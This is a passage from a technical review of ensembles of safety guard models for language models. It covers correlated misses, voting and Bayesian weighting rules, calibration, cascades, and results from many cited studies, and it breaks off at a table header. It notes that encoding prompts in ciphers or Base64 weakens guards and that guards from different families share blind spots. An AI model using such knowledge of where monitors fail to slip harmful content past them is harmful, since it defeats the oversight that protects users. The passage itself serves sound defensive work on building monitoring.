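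Kohli measured difficulty by how much people disagreed about each item. Shuffling each judge's errors among items of similar difficulty left an average correlation of 0.06, so the items that people find hard explain little of the overlap. The two results are compatible if different inputs are hard for models than for people. If so, an operator can't find an ensemble's likely joint misses by looking for prompts that human annotators disagree about.

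### Shared lineage and accuracy

Larger studies do find that models with a common origin make more similar mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used three datasets:

- answers from 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions, from a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open models;
- answers from 71 models to 14,042 questions, from Stanford's Helm leaderboard;
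- ratings by 20 models of 1,800 pairs of a résumé and a job description.

One study measured how often two models chose the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. Averaged over all pairs of models, the rate was 42% in the Hugging Face data, where random choices would give 13%, and 60% in the Helm data, where random choices would give 33%. The study then used regression to estimate how this rate depends on the models' developers, architectures and accuracy.

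On Hugging Face, sharing a developer added 6.6 percentage points and sharing a base architecture another 7.6. On Helm, where the architecture was often unknown, sharing a developer added only 2.2 points. The published coefficients imply an extra 5 points on Hugging Face and 13.5 on Helm when both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average. Shared lineage therefore mattered more than accuracy on Hugging Face but less on Helm. For the résumé ratings, which Kim and colleagues compared with human ratings, sharing a developer had about as large an effect as on Helm, but the effect was not statistically significant.

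Models from different companies can also give the same wrong answers. On Helm, a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues know of no public statement linking the two models.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reach a similar conclusion about accuracy with a different measure. They start from error consistency:

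κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Here c_obs is the share of items on which two models are both right or both wrong, and c_exp is the share expected from independent models with the same accuracies. κ equals φ when two guards have equal miss rates and are tested only on harmful inputs. Goel and colleagues extend the measure to use each model's probabilities and to count different wrong answers as disagreement. They find that mistakes become more alike as models become more capable.

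Goel and colleagues also had nine models mark answers from 39 models without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after allowing for accuracy (partial correlations of 0.35 to 0.65). A guard's family may therefore matter for another reason, since a guard that resembles the protected model may be more lenient towards that model's bad answers. However, the judges marked answers for correctness, not harm.

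### How both findings can hold

Kim and colleagues find that shared lineage matters, while Yang finds no advantage from mixing developers. These results conflict less than they seem to, because shared lineage adds to a correlation between models' errors that is already high without it. On Hugging Face, models of average accuracy that shared neither developer nor architecture still chose the same wrong option about 40% of the time, three times the random rate. On Helm, sharing a developer barely changed this rate. Yang's judges are strong commercial models, so they are probably closer to the Helm case. Yang also tested few pairs and could easily have missed such a small effect.

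Models from the same developer also vary in how closely they are related. Many open models are fine-tuned versions of one base model, whereas two commercial models from one developer may have been pretrained separately.

The studies also measure different kinds of overlap. Two models that both fail a multiple-choice question can still choose different wrong answers. A guard that judges a harmful prompt has only one wrong answer, "safe", so guards miss together whenever they fail on the same prompt. Models can often agree on wrong answers even if they rarely all fail on the same question. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), fifteen general-purpose models answered legal questions, and those that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. But all fifteen failed together on only 1.6% of the questions.

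Bad answer keys may explain part of the link between accuracy and overlapping errors. If a benchmark marks the wrong option as correct, every model good enough to find the true answer will give the same answer and be marked wrong. Guard benchmarks with disputed labels could inflate φ in the same way.

Dedicated guards probably fall between the two leaderboards. Most are fine-tuned from fairly small open models, like many entries on the Hugging Face leaderboard, so a shared base model could matter more for them than it did for Yang's judges. Shared training data would also raise the correlation across families. My best guess is that mixing families lowers φ modestly and leaves it well above zero.

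### Three-model ensembles on radiology questions

Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, tested complete ensembles, though of general-purpose models answering 200 multiple-choice radiology questions. They built four fixed ensembles of three models each and counted synchronized failures, meaning questions on which all three members chose the same wrong option. The table gives the rate of these failures when the models saw only the question and when they also received passages retrieved from a radiology reference site. The figures in the third row follow from the published averages.

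| Members | Question only | With retrieved passages |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B, Gemma 4 31B, Mistral Small 3.2 | 4.5% | 5.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large 3, DeepSeek-R1 | 7.0% | 9.0% |
| Llama 3 8B, Qwen3 32B, Mistral Large 3 | 4.5% | 6.0% |
| Qwen3 4B, 14B and 32B | 7.5% | 5.5% |
| Average | 5.9% | 6.5% |

The all-Qwen ensemble did worst when given only the questions and tied for best when also given retrieved passages. Each half point is a single question, and the members also differ in accuracy, so we can't tell from the table whether mixing families helped. Models from three different families can still fail together often. With retrieved passages, the ensemble of Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek models got 26 questions wrong by majority vote, and all three members gave the same wrong answer on 18 of them. They had all read the same passages, which may have led them to the same mistake.

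The equivalent rate could be higher for guards, because three guards passing the same harmful input is always a joint miss, whereas Wind and colleagues don't count questions on which three models chose different wrong options.

Without added text, all 34 models in the wider study, from seven families, got the same question wrong. On each of the 15 worst questions, more than half of the models chose an answer that could seriously harm a patient. Adding another of these models to an ensemble would help little on such questions.

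### Antivirus engines and security logs

Researchers studied how far misses overlap in antivirus software well before language models. *An experimental study of diversity with off-the-shelf antiVirus engines* (Gashi, Stankovic and colleagues, 2009) and *Diversity for Security* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) examined 1,599 malware samples that a network of decoy computers had collected over 178 days. The researchers sent the samples to 32 antivirus products through the scanning service VirusTotal and found that using more than one product significantly improved detection.

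This is encouraging for ensembles in general, but antivirus engines have a source of diversity that guards may lack. The engines in these studies matched files against signatures of known malware, so one engine can miss a new sample because its developer hasn't catalogued it yet, while a competitor has. Guards rely on what they learned in training, often from the same public examples.

*Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026) found little overlap in the false positives of five general-purpose models that searched security logs for signs of an attack. On raw logs, the models produced 37 distinct false positives, and only one came from more than one model. However, logs contain a great many files and processes that a model could wrongly flag, so two models are unlikely to flag the same one. The researchers didn't study misses, because a model that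 overlooks an attack often leaves no specific output to compare.

### What is known about dedicated guards

Several papers test guards from different families on the same inputs, but they report only each guard's separate results or how often the guards agree. In *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), Llama Guard, WildGuard and ShieldGemma judged the output of models that answer using retrieved documents. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.66 between Llama Guard and WildGuard and just under 0.5 between ShieldGemma and each of the other two.

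Llama Guard flagged 14% of the outputs and WildGuard 20%. These rates and the kappa between the two models imply that about 12% were flagged by both models and another 8% by WildGuard alone. That 8% could be harmful output that Llama Guard missed or harmless output that WildGuard wrongly flagged, and agreement figures can't show which.

Separate miss rates don't determine how often two guards miss the same prompt. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports that Qwen3Guard 8B caught 82% of the harmful prompts in a fixed test set and WildGuard caught 78%. The share that both missed could be anywhere from 0 to 18%. It would be about 4% if their misses were independent, and about 11% with a φ of 0.43, the value for Yang's judges. The researchers must have had the data to count joint misses, because they compared the guards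 with McNemar's test, which uses the number of prompts that one guard gets right and the other gets wrong.

Other results point to weaknesses that guards share across families. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) tested guards on harmful requests that the protected model had answered. Llama Guard 3 caught only about 5 of 105, so adding it to any other guard could catch at most about five more. Qwen3Guard showed a similar but less severe weakness.

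Further training on harmful examples raised Llama Guard's recall on these requests to 99%, but the guard then flagged 38% of indirectly worded harmless prompts. Adding harmless examples cut those false positives to 1.3% and lowered recall to about 90%. The same kind of training helped both guards, so their weakness seems more likely to come from gaps in their training data than from their base models.

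*TRACE* (2026) tested 18 guards and found another common weak spot. Encoding a prompt in a cipher or in Base64, a standard way of writing data as plain characters, damaged the guards' judgements more than any other attack strategy it covered. With Yang's chat models, by contrast, two judges were less likely to miss an action together if it contained an encoded or disguised command. This is one reason not to assume that correlations between large chat models carry over to small guards.

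One paper, *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026), counts joint misses, but only one of its two detectors, Llama Guard 3, is a guard model. The other, Latent Guard, reads the internal activity of the protected model. Both detectors let through 366 harmful requests phrased as persuasion that a protected Llama model then answered. The count was 411 for a Gemma model and 568 for a Qwen model.

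There is also some evidence that guards differ in which inputs they get wrong. *CorrectGuard* (2026) reports such differences among Granite Guardian, Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard when given the same inputs, and for that reason describes training a separate model to predict each guard's errors. It gives no figure for the overlap. Goel and colleagues urge researchers to publish each model's answer to every test item along with its overall score. With that data for guards, anyone could count how many items any two of them both miss.

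## Combining verdicts by vote or weight

Several guards can catch more together when their misses overlap less. How much of this benefit an operator gets, and how many false positives come with it, depends on the rule that combines the verdicts into one decision. Some rules count flags, and others weight each guard's verdict or score by its reliability. Most of the tests in this section use general-purpose models prompted as judges, and only one combines the scores of dedicated guards from different developers.

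### Counting flags

Under a k-of-n rule, the operator blocks an input if at least k of the n members flag it. The any-flag rule is k = 1, the unanimous rule is k = n, and the majority rule for three members is k = 2.

Suppose each member misses a share m of harmful inputs and flags a share f of harmless ones, independently of the others. The ensemble flags a harmless input when k or more members do:

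false positive rate = Σ C(n, j) · f^j · (1 − f)^(n − j), for j from k to n

It misses a harmful input when fewer than k members flag it, which means that at least n − k + 1 members miss it:

miss rate = Σ C(n, j) · m^j · (1 − m)^(n − j), for j from n − k + 1 to n

C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j members out of n. For three independent guards that each miss 10% of harmful inputs and flag 2% of harmless ones, the rules give very different results:

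- The any-flag rule misses 0.1³ = 0.1% and wrongly flags 1 − 0.98³ = 5.9%.
- The majority rule misses 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8% and wrongly flags 3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³ = 0.12%.
- The unanimous rule misses 1 − 0.9³ = 27.1% and wrongly flags 0.02³ = 0.0008%.

The any-flag rule cuts misses a hundredfold and nearly triples false positives, while the unanimous rule does roughly the reverse. The majority rule produces fewer misses and fewer false positives than a single guard, but this improvement depends heavily on the guards making errors independently.

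### Correlation shrinks the gains

In the earlier example of shared difficulty, 10% of harmful prompts are hard for every guard, and each guard misses those 82% of the time and the rest 2% of the time. Suppose also that 2% of harmless prompts look harmful, and that each guard flags those 51% of the time and the rest 1% of the time. Each guard still misses 10% of all harmful prompts and wrongly flags 2% of all harmless ones, but the correlation φ between two guards is now 0.64 for misses and 0.25 for false positives.

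| Rule | Misses, independent | False positives, independent | Misses, correlated | False positives, correlated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One guard | 10% | 2% | 10% | 2% |
| Any-flag | 0.1% | 5.9% | 5.5% | 4.7% |
| Majority | 2.8% | 0.12% | 9.3% | 1.1% |
| Unanimous | 27.1% | 0.0008% | 15.2% | 0.27% |

The any-flag rule still nearly halves the misses. The majority rule hardly reduces them, and its remaining benefit is halving the false positives. A weaker correlation doesn't change these results much. If φ for misses is 0.43, the median for Yang's judges, a similar calculation gives miss rates of 3.3% for the any-flag rule and 8.0% for the majority rule.

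Adding members does not help the majority rule either. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2026) assumes independent votes and derives a bound on the false positives of a vote among detectors, each attached to a different layer of one model. The bound falls exponentially towards zero as the number of voters grows. In the correlated example, where the independence assumption fails, five guards deciding by majority miss 9.6%, slightly more than three do, and a very large ensemble would miss 10%. Most members miss each hard prompt, so adding members makes it more certain that the majority will miss it. The false positive rate climbs back towards 2% for the same reason.

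Overlap between false positives makes a majority-rule ensemble block more harmless inputs, because two members have to be wrong about the same input before it is blocked. Under the any-flag rule, the same overlap reduces wrongful blocks, since two false positives on one input cause one block instead of two. The best partners for an any-flag ensemble would therefore miss different harmful inputs but wrongly flag the same harmless ones.

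### Weighting unequal members

An equal vote also ignores differences in accuracy. As *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) points out, two weaker models can outvote the strongest one. *To Ensemble or Not* (2024) reports an example of this with general-purpose models used to detect phishing. A majority vote of five models did no better than GPT-4 alone, because GPT-4 was much better than the others. A vote between only Gemini and PaLM, which were similarly accurate, brought a significant improvement. Both are Google models, so that gain isn't evidence that mixing developers helps.

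If members err independently, the best weights follow from Bayes' theorem. Let guard i have miss rate mᵢ and false positive rate fᵢ. A flag from this guard multiplies the odds that the input is harmful by (1 − mᵢ)/fᵢ, and a pass multiplies them by mᵢ/(1 − fᵢ). Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

S = Σ ln((1 − mᵢ)/fᵢ) over members that flag + Σ ln(mᵢ/(1 − fᵢ)) over members that pass

The operator blocks the input if S exceeds a threshold. The threshold depends on how common harmful inputs are and how serious each kind of error is. Chair and Varshney derived this rule in *Optimal Data Fusion in Multiple Sensor Detection Systems* (1986), for sensors that each send a yes-or-no decision to a central unit.

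When all members are equally accurate, S depends only on the number of flags, so the rule reduces to k-of-n for some k. With the three guards above, each flag multiplies the odds that an input is harmful by 45, and each pass divides them by about 10. If 1% of inputs are harmful, the chance of harm is 99.9% with three flags, 68% with two, and 0.5% with one, which is below average because the two passes outweigh the flag.

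Weighting matters when guards differ in accuracy. Suppose a strong guard misses 5% of harmful inputs and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, while two weak guards each miss 40% and wrongly flag 10%, and their errors are all independent. If only the strong guard flags an input, the odds that it is harmful rise about 19-fold. If both weak guards flag it and the strong one passes it, the odds less than double. A majority vote would block the second input and let the first through, even though the first is more likely to be harmful.

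Correlation undermines this rule too, because S counts shared evidence more than once. If an operator ran two copies of the same guard, a flag from both would multiply the odds by 45² = 2,025, although the second copy adds no information.

### Making scores comparable

A yes-or-no verdict leaves out the guard's confidence score. An operator could instead average the members' scores and block content when the average exceeds a threshold, but a score of 0.9 may mean something quite different from one guard to another.

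Suppose guard A always scores an input 0.99 or 0.01, while guard B's scores range from 0.3 to 0.7. If the ensemble averages the two scores and applies a threshold of 0.5, guard A's score determines every verdict, even if guard B is more accurate, because guard B's scores are too close to 0.5 to change the result.

A score is calibrated if it matches the frequency of harm, so that about 80% of the inputs that a guard scores at 0.8 are harmful. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, tested nine dedicated guards on twelve datasets. They sorted each guard's predictions into bands by confidence and compared the average confidence in each band with the share of correct predictions. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of predictions in each band:

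ECE = Σ (band size / total) · |accuracy − confidence|

A calibration error above 10% is usually considered poor. On prompts, the average error ranged from 14.4% for WildGuard to 28.5% for the original Llama Guard. These two guards and Llama Guard 3 all made most of their predictions on WildGuard's own test prompts with more than 90% confidence.

These averages hide large differences between datasets. On OpenAI's moderation data, Llama Guard's error was 9.0% and WildGuard's was 33.8%. On HarmBench prompts, Llama Guard had the higher error, at 68.1% compared with 6.3% for WildGuard. An operator therefore can't decide in advance which model's scores to trust more.

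Two methods help correct a guard's probabilities. Temperature scaling divides the raw numbers behind them by a constant chosen to fit labelled examples. Contextual calibration needs no labels. It estimates the guard's bias towards one answer from its response to an input without content, then removes that bias. Liu and colleagues found that contextual calibration worked better for prompts and temperature scaling for responses. Temperature scaling never changes how one guard ranks its inputs, so it makes no difference to a guard used alone with a freely chosen threshold and matters only when someone compares or combines scores from different guards.

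With calibrated scores, the weighting rule no longer needs yes-or-no verdicts. Each score pᵢ already reflects the share π of harmful inputs in the calibration data. The operator subtracts that share before adding up the evidence, since otherwise it would count once for every member:

log-odds of harm = logit(prior) + Σ (logit(pᵢ) − logit(π))

Here logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)), and the prior is the share of harmful inputs in real traffic.

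A guard model that is well calibrated on ordinary prompts may be poorly calibrated under attack. On a set of jailbreak prompts, WildGuard still classified well, with an F1 of 92.8%, but its calibration error was 34.9%.

### Learning the combination

An operator can fit the weights to data instead of assuming independence. A simple method is logistic regression, which predicts harm from the members' scores on labelled inputs. If two members nearly always agree, the fitted model can divide the weight between them, which avoids the double counting in the formula above. This method requires labelled inputs that resemble real traffic, and the weights may suit only those inputs.

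Even a single fitted number, such as a decision threshold, can fail to carry over to new data. *GuardNet* (Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues, 2026) averaged the scores of three small neural networks, which were not from different model families. On 50 synthetic prompts, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.65, a value chosen on those same prompts, increased the ensemble's F1 from 0.77 to 0.92. On 200 prompts from another benchmark, the best threshold was 0.80, and it gave an F1 of only 0.71.

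### AEGIS picks one expert

In *AEGIS*, the Nvidia paper that introduced the Aegis dataset, Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2024) built three guards from two model families. Two were versions of Llama Guard, and the third used Nvidia's 43-billion-parameter NeMo model. For each input, their system picks one guard at random, with probability proportional to the guard's weight, and uses only that guard's verdict. It doesn't combine verdicts, even though the word "ensemble" is in the paper's title.

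All weights start at 1. When feedback arrives from a human reviewer or a stronger model, the system multiplies each guard's weight by e^(−η·loss). Ghosh and colleagues set η = 0.05, so a full error reduces a guard's weight by about 5%. Over T inputs and K guards, the expected total loss is guaranteed to be at most that of the best single guard plus an amount proportional to √(T log K).

The guarantee is also limited, since it covers only performance close to the best member's. Ghosh and colleagues tested the system on OpenAI's moderation dataset, one prompt at a time with feedback from GPT-4, and its performance approached that of the best guard. They didn't compare it with a vote. The method suits an operator who doesn't know which guard is best or expects that to change, but unlike a vote, it can't catch inputs by pooling the guards' evidence.

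### R²-Guard reasons over categories

*R²-Guard* (Kang and Li, 2024) combines scores for individual harm categories from three dedicated classifiers: OpenAI's moderation service, the original Llama Guard and ToxicChat-T5, a small model trained on chatbot queries. It adds weighted logical rules, such as "self-harm instructions imply self-harm" and "self-harm implies unsafe".

The method considers every possible combination of true and false labels. The weight of a combination is its probability according to the classifiers, multiplied by e^w for each rule it satisfies, where w is that rule's weight. The final score is the share of the total weight that belongs to combinations in which the input is labeled unsafe.

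For example, suppose the classifiers give an input 0.6 for self-harm and 0.48 for unsafe. The only rule is that self-harm implies unsafe, with a weight of 1. The combination "self-harm but not unsafe" breaks the rule, so it is the only one not multiplied by e. The unsafe score rises from 0.48 to 0.60, which crosses a threshold of 0.5.

Kang and Li compared this with a plain ensemble that takes the highest category score from any of the same classifiers. They measured both by the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC), which summarises how well a guard ranks harmful inputs above harmless ones across all thresholds.

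| Dataset | OpenAI moderation | Llama Guard | ToxicChat-T5 | Highest score | R²-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation data | 0.870 | 0.788 | 0.787 | 0.876 | 0.926 |
| ToxicChat | 0.617 | 0.698 | 0.885 | 0.882 | 0.903 |
| XSTest | 0.778 | 0.765 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.878 |
| Overkill | 0.796 | 0.855 | 0.801 | 0.879 | 0.921 |
| BeaverTails | 0.728 | 0.789 | 0.761 | 0.797 | 0.830 |
| TwinSafety | 0.607 | 0.737 | 0.607 | 0.653 | 0.758 |
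| Average | 0.733 | 0.772 | 0.776 | 0.816 | 0.869 |

The R²-Guard figures are for its full version, which checks every combination. On average, the plain ensemble beat its best member by 0.04. But it did worse than the best member on three of the six datasets, and by a wide margin on TwinSafety, which Kang and Li wrote. The ensemble is useful because no member was best on every dataset. Choosing the best classifier for each dataset would have averaged 0.826, slightly more than the ensemble, but real traffic doesn't arrive sorted by dataset.

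In a second experiment, the three classifiers caught 64.5%, 82.4% and 54.1% of harmful requests from AdvBench, with no attack applied and a threshold of 0.5. The highest-score ensemble, which flags a request whenever any category score exceeds the threshold, caught 88.3%, so all three classifiers missed the other 11.7%. If their misses were independent, they would all have missed only 2.9%. In Yang's terms, the result is about 1.8 equivalent layers, where 3 would mean independence and 1.5 complete overlap. The ensemble missed a third fewer requests than the best classifier, but Kang and Li don't report how many harmless prompts it flagged at this threshold.

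### Mapping different categories to one policy

Guards cover different categories of harm, and a plain vote hides this. A vote of "safe" can mean either that a guard checked for a harm and found none or that it doesn't check for that harm. If only one of three guards covers profanity, a majority rule will pass nearly all profanity, no matter how good that guard is.

The operator can avoid this by writing a single list of prohibited harms and matching each guard's categories to it. For each harm, only the guards that cover it vote, and the operator ignores flags for content that the policy allows. The operator can give the same policy text to all guards that accept a written policy, such as gpt-oss-safeguard.

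Categories from different guards can be matched in only one direction. The original Llama Guard has one category for violence and hate, while the Aegis taxonomy separates them. An operator can merge the two Aegis categories into the broader one, but can't tell from a flag in the broader category which of the two harms triggered it. Reducing every verdict to safe or unsafe avoids the mismatch, and Liu and colleagues did this in their calibration study to compare guards fairly. But it also removes the category information an operator would need to ignore flags for permitted content.

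Anyone building an ensemble also has to decide how to treat borderline content. Annotators of the Aegis data could label an item "Needs Caution", and 148 of the 1,199 test items have that label. Ghosh and colleagues fine-tuned Llama Guard twice, once counting these items as unsafe (the defensive version) and once counting them as safe (the permissive version). The defensive version had the higher F1 on the Aegis test (0.85 vs. 0.76) but the lower F1 on OpenAI's moderation data (0.68 vs. 0.77). Their AUPRC differed by at most 0.003 on either dataset. The two versions rank content almost identically and differ mainly in the threshold at which they call it unsafe, so a split vote between them would reflect different policies rather than different judgments of harm.

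### HeteroGuard's trios of small judges

In *HeteroGuard*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of whether a vote across model families beats a vote within a single family. They prompted six small general-purpose chat models to act as judges, one each from the GLM, Llama, Qwen, Mistral, Phi and Gemma families, each with 4 to 9 billion parameters. They tested all 20 possible trios, each deciding by majority.

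Five target models answered 5,000 prompts, of which 30% were benign, 30% malicious, 20% complex and 20% borderline. Each judge received the prompt and the answer and returned a single digit for harmful or safe. One baseline also used a majority vote, taken over three runs of Llama 3.1 8B. The other was the dedicated guard Llama Guard 3 8B alone.

Each cell gives recall followed by the false positive rate, both in percent. The figures for mixed trios are medians over the 20 trios, so the two numbers in a cell may come from different trios.

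| Target model | Mixed trios | Three Llama judges | Llama Guard 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-9B-Chat | 43.6 / 3.5 | 49.6 / 5.4 | 31.6 / 6.8 |
| GLM-4-32B | 41.4 / 4.7 | 51.4 / 6.4 | 26.7 / 6.4 |
| phi-4 | 21.6 / 2.9 | 30.6 / 3.2 | 23.2 / 7.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | 49.5 / 10.8 | 37.9 / 4.8 | 36.0 / 4.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 68.2 / 12.9 | 36.6 / 4.8 | 13.2 / 0.6 |

Chen and colleagues emphasize the GLM targets, where the mixed trios had fewer false positives and higher precision than the three Llama judges. They argue that this gain doesn't come merely from flagging less, but the mixed trios also caught fewer harmful answers on these targets, as would happen with a stricter threshold. On the two Qwen targets, the mixed trios caught more harmful answers but also wrongly flagged more harmless ones. On all five targets, the ensemble with fewer false positives also had lower recall, so the results don't show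 that mixing families helps at an equal false positive rate.

The mixed trios beat Llama Guard on both measures for the two GLM targets. The three Llama judges also beat it on both measures for GLM-4-9B-Chat, and for GLM-4-32B they nearly doubled Llama Guard's recall at the same false positive rate. Mixing families therefore doesn't explain the advantage over the dedicated guard.

Performance depended heavily on which models were in the trio. For Qwen3.5-9B, the middle half of the trios had false positive rates from 5.4% to 15.3%. The reference labels came from a single large Qwen model. An independent model agreed with it on 99 of 100 answers, but the Qwen model had labeled only nine of those harmful, so this is a weak check on the harmful labels, which matter most. Half of the trios include a Qwen judge, which may benefit from judging harm the way the reference model does.

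Chen and colleagues show that the share of harmful answers, averaged over trios and targets, rises with each additional judge that flags an answer, most steeply from one judge to two. Across the five targets, harmful answers were typically 4 to 8 times as common among answers flagged by a majority as among all answers. But for phi-4, which rarely gave harmful answers, the median precision was only 8.6%, so more than nine in ten flagged answers were harmless.

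Chen and colleagues conclude that the system is a triage mechanism, not a complete guardrail. It can sort answers by risk and send those with split votes for review, but it still misses many harmful answers.

### A weighted mixture at GovTech Singapore

GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, screens prompts to public-service chatbots for attacks. In *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models*, Le, Goh and Tang (2026) tested whether several general-purpose judges detect attacks better than one. Of their 929 prompts, 770 are harmless ones chosen from real traffic, including some legitimate instructions that resemble attacks. The other 159 are attacks that an automated system wrote and refined against the chatbots.

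The five judges were GPT-5.1, GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Gemini 3 Flash. Each had to set aside any fictional or academic framing, classify the request, criticise its own draft verdict and give a final verdict with low, medium or high confidence. Le and colleagues converted each final verdict to one of six scores, from 0 for a high-confidence "safe" to 1 for a high-confidence "attack". The mixture takes a weighted average of the judges' scores and flags a prompt if the average exceeds a threshold.

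The weights and threshold were chosen for the best F1 on four fifths of the data and tested on the remaining fifth, and this was repeated five times. The single judges' thresholds were also tuned, which makes the comparison fairer than most.

| Number of judges | Best combination | F1 | Combinations that beat their best subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-5.1 | 0.880 | – |
| 2 | GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini | 0.896 | 4 of 10 |
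| 3 | The same pair and Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.901 | 2 of 10 |
| 4 | The same trio and Gemini 3 Flash | 0.899 | 0 of 5 |

The best trio scored two points higher than the best single judge, which is roughly six fewer errors among 929 prompts. It was the best of 25 combinations, so some of the gain may be luck. Le and colleagues call the gains modest and warn that larger mixtures are more likely to do worse.

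The two models in the best pair came from the same developer. Pairing GPT-5.1 with Claude Haiku gave an F1 of 0.886, and pairing GPT-5.1 with either Gemini model gave 0.882 or less. But combining models from one developer didn't always help, since the two Gemini models together did worse than the better of them alone. A model's accuracy on its own also didn't reliably predict whether adding it would help. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite was the weakest judge on its own, but adding it to the best pair raised F1 slightly, while adding the more accurate Gemini 3 Flash lowered F1.

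### What a fair comparison requires

An ensemble can catch more harm than any of its members simply because it flags more content. Lowering one guard's threshold could give some of the same benefit. A fair test therefore adjusts the best member's threshold to match the ensemble's false positive rate, then compares how much harm each catches.

In the correlated example above, the any-flag rule cut misses from 10% to 5.5% but raised false positives from 2% to 4.7%. Suppose a single guard's scores for harmful and harmless inputs follow two normal curves with equal spread. Lowering its threshold until it also flags 4.7% of harmless inputs would cut its misses to about 4.9%, so one guard would do better than three under the any-flag rule. The majority rule does better than a single guard. It misses 9.3% with a false positive rate of 1.1%, while a single guard with that false positive rate would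 miss about 15%.

An ensemble must also beat the best single guard that needs the same amount of computation. Three guards with 8 billion parameters each need about as much computation as one with 24 billion, and the larger guard might be a better use of it. The benchmark by Harsh and colleagues showed, though, that larger guards aren't always more accurate. Even guards of the same size can differ. *Exstill* (2026) reports that its own 4-billion-parameter guard matched Qwen3Guard 4B to within a point at detecting harm, while flagging less than half as many harmless prompts that merely sound harmful. A better single guard can thus bring the kind of improvement that operators hope to get from a vote.

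None of the studies in this section meets both conditions. Kang and Li come closest with dedicated guards because they report AUPRC, which doesn't depend on a chosen threshold. But AUPRC averages over many false positive rates instead of fixing one. Le and colleagues tuned thresholds for both single judges and mixtures to maximize F1, so a mixture could score higher with either more or fewer false positives. Chen and colleagues collected only yes-or-no answers from their judges, so there was no threshold to adjust. None of the three studies compared an ensemble with a single guard of the same total cost.

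Comparisons with a weak baseline are even less informative. *Efficient and Adaptable Detection of Malicious LLM Prompts via Bootstrap Aggregation* (2026) combines nine copies of Prompt Guard, Meta's small attack detector, each fine-tuned on a different dataset. The ensemble clearly beat the original Prompt Guard, but the original had none of this extra training, so the result doesn't show how much of the gain came from combining guards. A single copy fine-tuned on all nine datasets would have been a better baseline.

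## Cascades of guards

In a cascade, guards run in sequence, and each later guard runs only on inputs that an earlier one selects. A vote runs every guard on every input, so a cascade uses much less compute if a small guard can decide most inputs. The method predates language models. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces it to a 2001 object detector whose first layer used little compute and rejected the vast majority of negative examples. Most of the evidence below comes from dedicated guards, but little of it tests a mix of families because developers usually pair a small and a large model from the same family.

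### Three designs

The designs differ in which inputs reach the second guard:

- In a recheck cascade, the second guard sees only what the first one flagged, and the operator blocks an input only if both flag it.
- In a backstop cascade, the second guard sees only what the first one passed, and the operator blocks an input if either flags it.
- In a band cascade, the second guard sees only inputs that score near the first guard's threshold, and its verdict on those is final.

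Let the guards miss shares m1 and m2 of harmful inputs and flag shares f1 and f2 of harmless ones. Let j be the share of harmful inputs that both guards miss and k the share of harmless inputs that both flag. The two-guard formula gives j from the miss rates m1 and m2, and k from the false positive rates f1 and f2.

Recheck: miss rate = m1 + m2 − j, false positive rate = k

Backstop: miss rate = j, false positive rate = f1 + f2 − k

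In a two-guard cascade, the second guard can either recheck inputs the first one flags or act as a backstop for inputs the first one passes. A recheck gives the same verdicts as the unanimous rule, and a backstop gives the same verdicts as the any-flag rule, but the cascade runs the second guard only when its answer could change the outcome. A recheck removes false positives but lets through everything the first guard misses. A backstop catches some of those misses but adds the second guard's false positives to the first's.

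A band cascade has two thresholds. Inputs that score below the lower one pass, and inputs above the upper one are blocked. Say that a share m_low of harmful inputs falls below the band and a share u_h inside it, while a share f_high of harmless inputs falls above the band and a share u_s inside it. If the second guard misses m2′ of the harmful inputs in the band and flags f2′ of the harmless ones there, then

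Band: miss rate = m_low + u_h·m2′, false positive rate = f_high + u_s·f2′

However good the second guard is, the miss rate can't fall below m_low, because the second guard never sees the first guard's confident misses.

The expected cost per input is c1 + r·c2, where c1 and c2 are the costs of running each guard and r is the share of inputs passed on. If a share h of the traffic is harmful, r is

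- h(1 − m1) + (1 − h)f1 for a recheck,
- h·m1 + (1 − h)(1 − f1) for a backstop,
- h·u_h + (1 − h)u_s for a band.

A cascade costs less than running the second guard on all traffic only if r is below 1 − c1/c2. Most traffic is harmless, so r is close to f1 for a recheck and close to 1 for a backstop. A backstop therefore saves almost nothing, so its operator may as well run both guards in parallel, which reduces latency.

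### A worked example

Suppose that 1% of inputs are harmful. A small guard from one model family misses 20% of harmful inputs and flags 5% of harmless ones. A large guard from another family misses 10%, flags 2% and costs ten times as much to run. For the band design, suppose also that the small guard confidently passes 10% of harmful inputs and confidently flags 1% of harmless ones, and that another 20% of harmful inputs and 10% of harmless ones fall in the band.

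The correlated columns use a φ of 0.4 for both misses and false positives, close to the median that Yang measured for misses. They are also based on the assumption that the large guard's chance of error depends only on whether the small guard's score is on the wrong side of its original threshold.

| System | Misses, independent | False positives, independent | Misses, correlated | False positives, correlated | Cost |
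|---|---|---|---|---|---|
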